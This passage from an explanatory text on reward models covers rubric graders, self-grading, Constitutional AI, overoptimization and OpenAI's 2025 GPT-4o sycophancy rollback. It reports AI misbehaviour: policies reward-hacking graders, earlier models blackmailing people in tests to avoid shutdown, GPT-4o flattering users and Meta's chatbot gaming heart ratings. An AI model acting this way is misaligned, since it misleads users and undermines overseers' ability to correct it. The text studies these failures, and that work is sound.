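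Their 7-billion-parameter judge chose correctly 91% of the time on new pairs made the same way, against 63% for Claude Opus 4.1 with search tools. Another judge trained on the same data but without tools reached 68%, so looking things up probably helped a lot. On two established benchmarks, however, the new judge averaged 78.5%, against 78.1% for an existing judge that had no tools but used 15 times as much training data. The new judge may have learned partly to recognize answers written from a document, which is useful for checking facts but isn't the same as knowing what a user wants.

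### Rubric graders

A *rubric grader* is a language model that scores outputs against written criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used one to train a model on medical and scientific questions that have no single correct answer. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. The grader decided whether an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ met each one, and the reward was the weighted share that it met:

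$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. An answer key is the special case with one criterion, "the answer is correct".

The weights in a rubric can affect which drafts training reinforces. Gunjal and colleagues gave 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a rubric for the wedding email asks it to decline clearly (essential), thank the hosts (important), wish the couple well (optional) and avoid false statements (pitfall). The polite and truthful draft B does everything except wish the couple well, and scores $2.6/2.9 = 0.90$. A draft that invents a funeral but meets the other criteria scores $2.0/2.9 = 0.69$, while the curt but honest "Can't come" scores $1.9/2.9 = 0.66$. If most drafts in a group were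 curt, training would reinforce the lie. Once someone noticed the problem, they could put the curt draft ahead of the lie by raising the weight on avoiding false statements above 1.0.

The researchers also gave the grader the whole rubric and let it choose one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked better than adding up fixed weights. The weighting then depended partly on the grader's judgment rather than on written rules.

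On 1,000 medical conversations, a model trained with this kind of rubric scored 35.9%, against 23.9% for one trained on a grader's scores without a rubric. Rubrics written by people gave about the same result, 34.8%. Showing the grader a reference answer instead of a rubric gave 31.7%, and rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%. A large part of the benefit apparently came from telling the grader what a good answer contains, in whatever form. Because this test also used a language model as the grader, a set of multiple-choice science questions is a better check. On those, the rubric method beat direct scoring by up to 7% in relative terms.

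### When the policy grades itself

The policy model can also act as the judge. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 writes several answers and compares them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics express the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, others target known kinds of reward hacking, and human annotators write more for particular situations. K2 is allowed to weigh most of these criteria against its own assessment of quality.

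Moonshot first taught K2 to judge by training it on preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge with K2's answers to problems that a program can check. It hoped that a judge that got better at recognizing correct solutions would also get better at recognizing good stories.

Self-grading still keeps more of the separation proposed in 2018 than DPO does, because the model writes text and judges which text is better as two separate tasks. It may write a false excuse and then give it a lower grade when a rubric mentions honesty. The developer can also have the model grade any text and read the result.

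However, K2 is prone to the same mistakes when it writes answers and when it judges them. If it has learned a false medical claim, it is likely to include the claim in an answer and then approve it. The judge's standard can also shift during training, so a rise in the average score could mean either that the answers have improved or that the judge has become more lenient. The score alone can't show which. Updating the judge on mathematics limits this drift only if skill at checking mathematics carries over to judging qualities such as tact, and it may not.

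A developer could instead freeze the judge while the policy trains. This would keep the standard fixed, but the judge, like the frozen Atari reward model, couldn't adapt to new behavior.

### How developers combine rewards

Most of the recent reports describe a mixture of automatic checks and written criteria. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot used rules for tasks with checkable results and generative reward models for general requests. It also added generative reward models to the automatic checks for programming and search agents, because a program can pass its tests and still be ugly or ignore part of the request. It used several alternative rubrics so that the policy couldn't adapt to a single one.

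Learned judgment can supplement an automatic check as well as replace it. A check of the final answer gives full marks to a correct result reached by faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalize such reasoning. It also describes work in which combining checks and rubrics worked better than using either alone.

Developers use preference rewards at different points in training. DeepSeek left them until the end and kept that phase short. Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA put RLHF first in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), then trained on instructions, mathematics, programming and software engineering in turn. They found that RLHF made answers less wordy and improved reasoning, and that later stages rarely undid earlier gains. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage that trains on mathematics, chat, safety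 and other tasks together. It calls the whole stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is a loose use of the term if it covers the quality of a conversation.

### AI judgments under written principles

Moonshot's rubrics belong to a practice that Anthropic introduced in December 2022 with Constitutional AI. Yuntao Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. A model first criticized and rewrote its own answers using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. Then a language model read pairs of new answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle drawn from the list. The researchers trained an ordinary preference model on these choices, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and used it as the reward.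 This kept the 2018 structure but replaced the user with an AI judge for questions of harm.

Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, is much longer and mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants. Anthropic says that its Claude models use the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers. Leike describes a more targeted use of generated data in *Alignment is not solved*. Earlier models often blackmailed people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made example answers, new training prompts and synthetic data for its reward models, and Leike reports that the rate of this kind of misbehavior has been close to zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because Anthropic made these changes together, the result doesn't show how much the reward data contributed.

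OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior as the Model Spec. In December 2024 it described deliberative alignment, a method that teaches its reasoning models the text of its safety policies and scores their answers partly with a judge model that has access to the relevant policy. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes combining a reward model trained on human preferences with a "critic", a language model that grades answers against set rubrics. All three companies have therefore described AI judges that work from written criteria, but none has published enough to show how much of the total reward comes from these judges.

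### Whether written criteria replace learned intentions

Leike and colleagues proposed learning a reward function because nobody could write one down. A rubric criterion such as "the email is tactful" works only with a reader who already knows what tact is, because no program can compute tact from the characters in an email. The criterion is therefore not a reward function in their sense, even though writing a rubric looks like writing down a reward. Language models learned what tact is from human writing before anyone gave them a rubric, a possibility the 2018 paper had allowed for.

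Written criteria therefore still depend on the first assumption, but in a different form. The model has to learn what the author meant by the words, and the author has to include everything that matters. The second requirement is the old problem of specification, although a criterion such as "avoid false statements" covers far more cases than a rule that subtracts points for the word "funeral".

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two sources of error. The study trained models on medical and scientific questions and had a panel of stronger models from other families check the results. With weak graders, much of the improvement was false, because the policy had learned to write answers that the graders wrongly marked as meeting the criteria. Stronger graders made this much less common but did not eliminate it. Even with stronger graders, answers became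 more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the panel rated them worse overall when it judged without a rubric. Most criteria reward an answer for containing something, so adding a paragraph can earn points and seldom loses any. The panel also consisted of language models, which may make some of the same mistakes as the graders.

A better grader can fix the first kind of error, but someone has to change the rubric to fix the second. For research tasks that are hard to measure, Leike suggests writing a rubric, then repeatedly training against it and refining it until it is hard to hack. This is similar to what the developer did by repeatedly amending the points for answering email. The process should work better with a grader that understands the criteria, but a person still has to notice when a high-scoring answer is bad.

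Written criteria also change whose intentions the agent is trained to follow. In the 2018 design, the reward model learned from the user's choices, so a user who liked blunt emails would have ended up with an agent that wrote them. A company's rubric applies the company's idea of a good email to everyone, unless it requires the grader to find out what each user prefers.

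## Reward models that score well on tests and fail in training

Leike and colleagues assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy, but they didn't say how high. Developers usually measure accuracy by holding back some human comparisons from training and counting how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Researchers have since found reward models that do well on this measure but still produce bad policies when used in training, so the percentage of correct comparisons can't determine what accuracy is sufficient.

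### Agreement with the people who gave the labels

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contract labelers rank sets of four to nine answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI also divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Another set of labelers, who had produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

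The reward model therefore matched a labeler about as often as a second labeler did. Whether it could have done better depends on why the labelers disagreed. If each labeler independently picks the better answer with probability $q$, two labelers agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 72.6% when $q$ is about 0.84. A reward model that always identified the better answer would then match a labeler 84% of the time, so the actual model's 72.4% would leave plenty of room for improvement. But the labelers would also agree 72.6% of the time if they were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then no model could match a labeler more than 72.6% of the time.

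Some of the disagreement was probably error. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But throwing out the less reliable labelers' work didn't help, and usually made the reward model less accurate.

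A reward model with 72% accuracy was good enough to make InstructGPT a much better assistant than GPT-3, the model it started from. Labelers preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. One side effect was unnecessary hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. OpenAI had told labelers to reward humility, and suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedged answers.

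### Harder tests

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be difficult for reward models that had nearly mastered older tests. Most of its 1,865 questions come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% on those. The best of more than 100 reward models in the 2025 paper averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The 66.3% is less bad than it looks, because a model that was right about 87% of the time when comparing two answers would, if its errors were independent, beat all three wrong answers only 66% of the time.

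One part of the benchmark covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. If it scored "red" much higher, training would produce a policy that always said "red", and ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the problem.

More recent benchmarks show similar gaps. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) tested judges on text and images, using pairs on which human experts strongly agreed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 75–80% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people. Disagreement among the labelers therefore can't explain the gap.

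Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, came closer to the 2018 setting, where only one user's wishes count. Both answers in each of their pairs were good by general standards, but only one met a particular user's needs. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72.4% to 75.9% correct depending on the subject. It had also written the answers, which may have given it an advantage. The main test showed the judges nothing about the user, so these figures measure how far general good taste can substitute for knowing the person. (Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general, which would have given the judges a hint.)

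Such a benchmark is meant to let developers find out whether a reward model works without having to train a policy. Malik and colleagues first tested this by having 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, and the scores predicted the results poorly. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers produced bad policies because they had been built from a different language model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues concluded that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

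### Two judges with nearly equal scores

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) describes two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored almost the same on benchmarks but produced different results as soon as they were used in training. Qwen3-14B is a general language model, and RRM-32B is a specialized judge. Both were used as generative reward models, so the researchers could read the reasons they gave.

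| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

(The RewardBench 2 figures come from a version with two answers per question, so they are not comparable with the 84.1% above.)

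The researchers used each judge to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written beforehand. The policy earned a reward of 1 if its answer won and −1 if it didn't. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy also kept improving on tests of science, programming, instruction following and conversation. With RRM-32B, its average score on those tests collapsed, which the reward alone would not have revealed.

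The last two columns of the table offer a possible explanation. They give the share of correct judgments that Lai and colleagues call *spuriously correct*, meaning that the judge picked the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and offers advice in a bulleted list, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that bullet points are easier to scan.

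This mistake doesn't lower the judge's score on a fixed test, because the sympathetic answer happens to have the bullet points. During training, the policy can produce bullet points without sympathy, and a judge that relies on formatting will reward it for doing so. Similarly, if a judge of wedding emails favored truthful drafts only because they tended to be longer, the policy would learn to write longer emails, and their truthfulness wouldn't affect the score.

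Training judges in the usual way, by rewarding them for correct choices, raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% but also raised its rate of spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. The proposed remedy, R-Align, rewards the judge only if its choice is correct and its explanation identifies the same deciding factor as a reference explanation. With R-Align, accuracy reached 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%.

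Policies trained with the improved judge also did better. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks before training. Its average rose to 59.1 with the original Qwen3-14B as judge, 59.4 with the conventionally trained judge, and 61.7 with the R-Align judge. Most of the gain came from open-ended conversation, and the mathematics scores fell slightly. Across the judges in the study, accuracy correlated with the quality of the resulting policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the share of judgments that were right for the right reason correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96.

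Those correlations come from only a handful of judges, so a single collapsed policy can change them a lot. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's explanation matched, so "the right reason" mostly means a reason that matches Gemini's explanation. The researchers compared its decisions with people's in only 53 cases, though agreement there was high. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, which Malik and colleagues had found to matter. This can't explain R-Align's advantage over conventional training, since both started from Qwen3-14B, but it may explain part of the collapse under RRM-32B.

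### What an average leaves out

Even without spurious reasoning, high average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most in training. The reward model in the earlier example greatly overrates only one draft in 1,000, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of being one of those drafts. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs contain such a draft, so these errors lower measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, less than the margin of error in OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than picking the highest-scoring sample, because each overrated draft the policy produces makes similar drafts more common.

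*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this point. Its upper bound on the quality lost by picking the highest-scoring of $N$ samples depends on the reward model's largest error rather than its average one. Choosing among the samples at random, with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$ for a sample that scores $r$, can limit the damage. If a draft with an invented funeral scores 3 and nine honest drafts score 2, picking the top score always selects the lie, but the random rule with $\beta = 1$ selects it only 23% of the time. In the study's experiments, the random rule helped when the reward model was weak.

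Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives bad drafts 0.50 and good drafts 0.51 ranks every pair correctly, and so does one that gives them 0 and 1. If half the drafts are good, a draft's reward differs from the average by 0.005 under one model and by 0.5 under the other, so with the simple policy gradient rule the policy learns 100 times more slowly from the narrow scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are reward models at those levels such that the one at the first level teaches much more slowly, because its scores vary less across the policy's initial answers. The first level can be the higher of the two. (GRPO would cancel a plain difference in scale, such as 0.50 and 0.51 against 0 and 1.)

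Some reward model errors help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes a policy that could produce bad, mediocre or excellent answers. If the reward model overrates the mediocre answer, the policy can take much longer to reach the excellent one. Underrating the mediocre answer is also a mistake, but it can speed up training. A benchmark that only counts mistakes would penalize both reward models.

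Lukas Fluri and colleagues addressed the first assumption most directly in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They asked whether a small average error on the training distribution guarantees a good policy. Suppose the data contain 1,000 kinds of draft in equal numbers and the average error is 0.01 points. The reward model could be off by 0.01 on every kind, which is harmless. It could also be right about 999 kinds and overrate the remaining one by 10 points. A policy that maximizes the learned reward would then write only that kind.

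They proved that if the data cover every possible behavior, a small enough average error guarantees that the resulting policy is nearly as good as the best one. In the example, an average error below 0.0001 means that no kind of draft can be off by more than 0.1, so the highest-scoring draft is at most 0.2 points worse than the best. But the required error shrinks as behaviors become rarer in the data, and a language model can write an enormous number of different emails. For any fixed average error, if a bad policy relies only on behavior that is rare enough in the data, some reward model within that error makes the policy optimal. Fluri and colleagues showed that similar problems remain when training penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model.

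The theorem covers the worst case. It shows that a reward model can have a low average error and still be harmful, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. It also assumes that the policy fully exploits the learned reward, which may not happen in real training.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when policies are optimized against a reward model. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the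 gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, which measures how far training has moved the policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

and for picking the best of $n$ samples it followed $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$. Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization counteracts it. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact.

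With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e \approx 2.7$, where the gain is 1.36. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, where the policy is no better than it was before training, and beyond that point it is worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike the training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the data, so the reward model learns to score length highly. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, and at some point extra length stops helping. Random noise in the reward model is not enough to explain why quality falls rather than just leveling off. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the two vary equally, then on average half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality, so quality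 still rises.

The larger policy did not overoptimize more than the smaller one. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same distance. This is mildly encouraging for the 2018 hope of reusing a reward model with a stronger agent. But Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes, and they warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

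The problem persists in methods that drop the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length changed the curves but did not prevent the decline.

### Larger reward models and steadier training

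Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed in reinforcement learning. The table shows how this would change the illustrative curve, and the effect of retraining the reward model once, halfway through.

| Distance $d$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.5$, retrained halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 | 1.63 | 2.30 |
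| 5.0 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 2.71 |
| 7.4 | 0.00 | 1.48 | 2.56 |
| 10.0 | −1.51 | 0.79 | 1.95 |

In 2025, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found a similar advantage for larger reward models. They trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same policy. Scores on the original RewardBench differed modestly, from 92.0% for the smallest model to 95.2% for the largest. In training, the policy learned to raise the smallest model's score by writing longer answers, but answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest model. Training with the largest model also led to better conversation and about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition. However, the reward model with the highest benchmark score did not always produce the best policy.

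Training collapsed early with the smallest reward model. To delay this, Wang and colleagues limited extreme rewards and changed how training averages over long and short answers. They limited the rewards with the function $\tanh$, which never exceeds 1. If one of eight answers scores far above seven equal ones, its standardized reward is 2.65, however large the original gap. Applying $\tanh$ reduces this to 0.99, so a single overrated answer has less influence. Together, the two changes extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. Limiting the rewards raised the policy's conversation score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered its style-corrected score from 46.6 to 45.8. Training with the largest reward model needed none of these measures.

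Another common safeguard is to penalize the policy for drifting from the initial policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the initial one but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from it. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

### More comparisons

More human judgments should help too, but the returns diminish quickly. Gao and colleagues saw almost no improvement over chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and steady gains after that, without finding a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their simplified model, the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain from training can't exceed

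$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the most they can do is identify the best of those. The best of $n$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above average, which grows very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from about $4.2\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

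The formula also implies that a developer should let the policy's movement grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. With ten times as many comparisons, the developer can add about 2.3 to $K$, but moving the policy further risks overoptimization.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each reward model could achieve closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ itself fitted almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence against faster growth than for the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training a policy, and they have not yet tested the law with human judgments.

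This is discouraging for the first assumption, because a user who wants a noticeably better agent may have to supply many times more feedback of the same kind.

### Several reward models, and retraining during use

A developer can score answers cautiously by using several reward models, called an ensemble, and taking, for example, the lowest score. If three models each overrate one draft in 1,000 and their errors are independent, all three overrate the same draft only once in a billion. But models that learn from the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes, and if all three overrate invented funerals, the lowest score is still too high. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

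Retraining on the policy's latest answers attacks the cause of the decline more directly, because it brings the unfamiliar answers into the training data. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that each new reward model starts a fresh curve with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After $k$ equal rounds covering a total distance $d$, the gold score would be

$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k)$$

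This equals $k\,R(d/k)$, so two rounds would double the highest achievable gain and ten rounds would multiply it by ten. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this growth can't continue indefinitely, and they did not test the estimate by retraining. The estimate also leaves out the resources that retraining requires, which were one of DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding neural reward models in R1's reasoning training.

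Choosing comparisons carefully can reduce the number that people need to make. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed reward function and corrects it using comparisons between a trusted reference policy and the policy that currently scores highest. If the agent has found a loophole, these comparisons are likely to expose it. The paper proves limits on the total loss during learning that match those of an earlier method, but it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is hard to satisfy for tasks such as writing a tactful email.

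All these remedies bring the reward model closer to the judgments it learns from. In the experiments with a gold model, those judgments were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work, because human labelers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. A larger reward model would learn that mistake more accurately, and retraining would add more examples of it.

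## What GPT-4o learned from users' ratings in 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with people and flattered them when it should have corrected them. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' ratings, which turned out to be a poor measure of what those users wanted.

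### Four days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

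OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

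Changes to training can pass separate tests and still fail in combination. Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a curt email to the hosts of a wedding and asks whether it is ready to send. The primary reward scores an honest answer (it will seem rude) 1 point higher than "It's perfect!", but two changes to training each add 0.6 to the flattering answer's score. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.4 higher, but with both it scores 0.2 lower. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights or say what happened when one change was left out, so it is unknown how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

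OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

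The trial was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to give answers that earn a thumbs-up will do well in a trial that counts thumbs-ups, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers provided the only check that didn't depend on what users liked in the moment.

### Intention, approval and prediction

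The assumption that a model can learn user intentions covers three different things: what a user intends, what they approve of in the moment, and how they rate a response. For example, a user who asks for feedback on an email intends not to offend their hosts, but in the moment they may approve of hearing that the email is perfect. The reward model predicts whether they will press thumbs-up.

Ratings held back from training can reveal where the prediction differs from the approval, but not where the approval differs from the intention.

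*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained to predict when users of its chatbot would give an answer a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to earn hearts, the model's average score correlated with the actual rate of hearts at 0.95. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized proper refusals because people seldom give them hearts.

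The researchers then trained chatbots against this model together with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye early, sometimes repeatedly, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Unlike in ordinary overoptimization, users did give more hearts, but helpfulness declined.

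Users can also approve of answers that work against their interests outside the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom talked to a sycophantic chatbot about personal conflicts. In the 2025 preprint, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than the alternatives, so a thumbs-up button would have recorded those conversations as successes. Yet a single affirming answer left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship, as Fortune (2026) reported.

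### Who plays the user in practice

The 2018 paper describes a single user, but developers of widely used assistants split that user's role among many people, who judge different things. Some are hired raters who compare answers in batches. For Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts. People who pressed the heart button in Meta's chatbot may not have thought they were training anything.

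Developers can also extract judgments from conversations in which users gave no rating. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read users' next messages and infer how satisfied they were with the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The researchers therefore also counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. A reward model trained on the resulting 186,000 labeled answers did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on preference comparisons.

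Some users had complained when the chatbot rightly refused a request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to look for such complaints, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. This raised how often the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered how often the model preferred a helpful answer when the request was harmless, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Deciding which complaints to ignore is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the developers had to make it because it couldn't be determined from the users' messages.

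### Do raters prefer flattery?

Researchers had doubted the reliability of human ratings well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) compared answers that corrected a user's misconception with answers that persuasively agreed with it, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Vanity is an unlikely explanation for their mistakes, since they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up.

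Sharma and colleagues also analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model label each user's claim as valid, invalid or something in between. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

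| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest overall, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn it from them. But a reward model could still learn to favor inappropriate agreement from good judgments. If most users in the data are right, agreement with the user predicts the raters' choices well, and the reward model may also favor it when users are wrong. AI judges may not avoid this problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, and it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more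 often than with rubrics that played those values down.

### Disagreement and minority preferences

The last column of the table also shows that ratings depend on who the raters are. Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly favored answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators, from five countries, slightly favored answers that didn't. The raters can't account for the whole difference, because the datasets contain different questions and answers. But raters disagree even about the same answers, as InstructGPT's labelers did on more than a quarter of comparisons.

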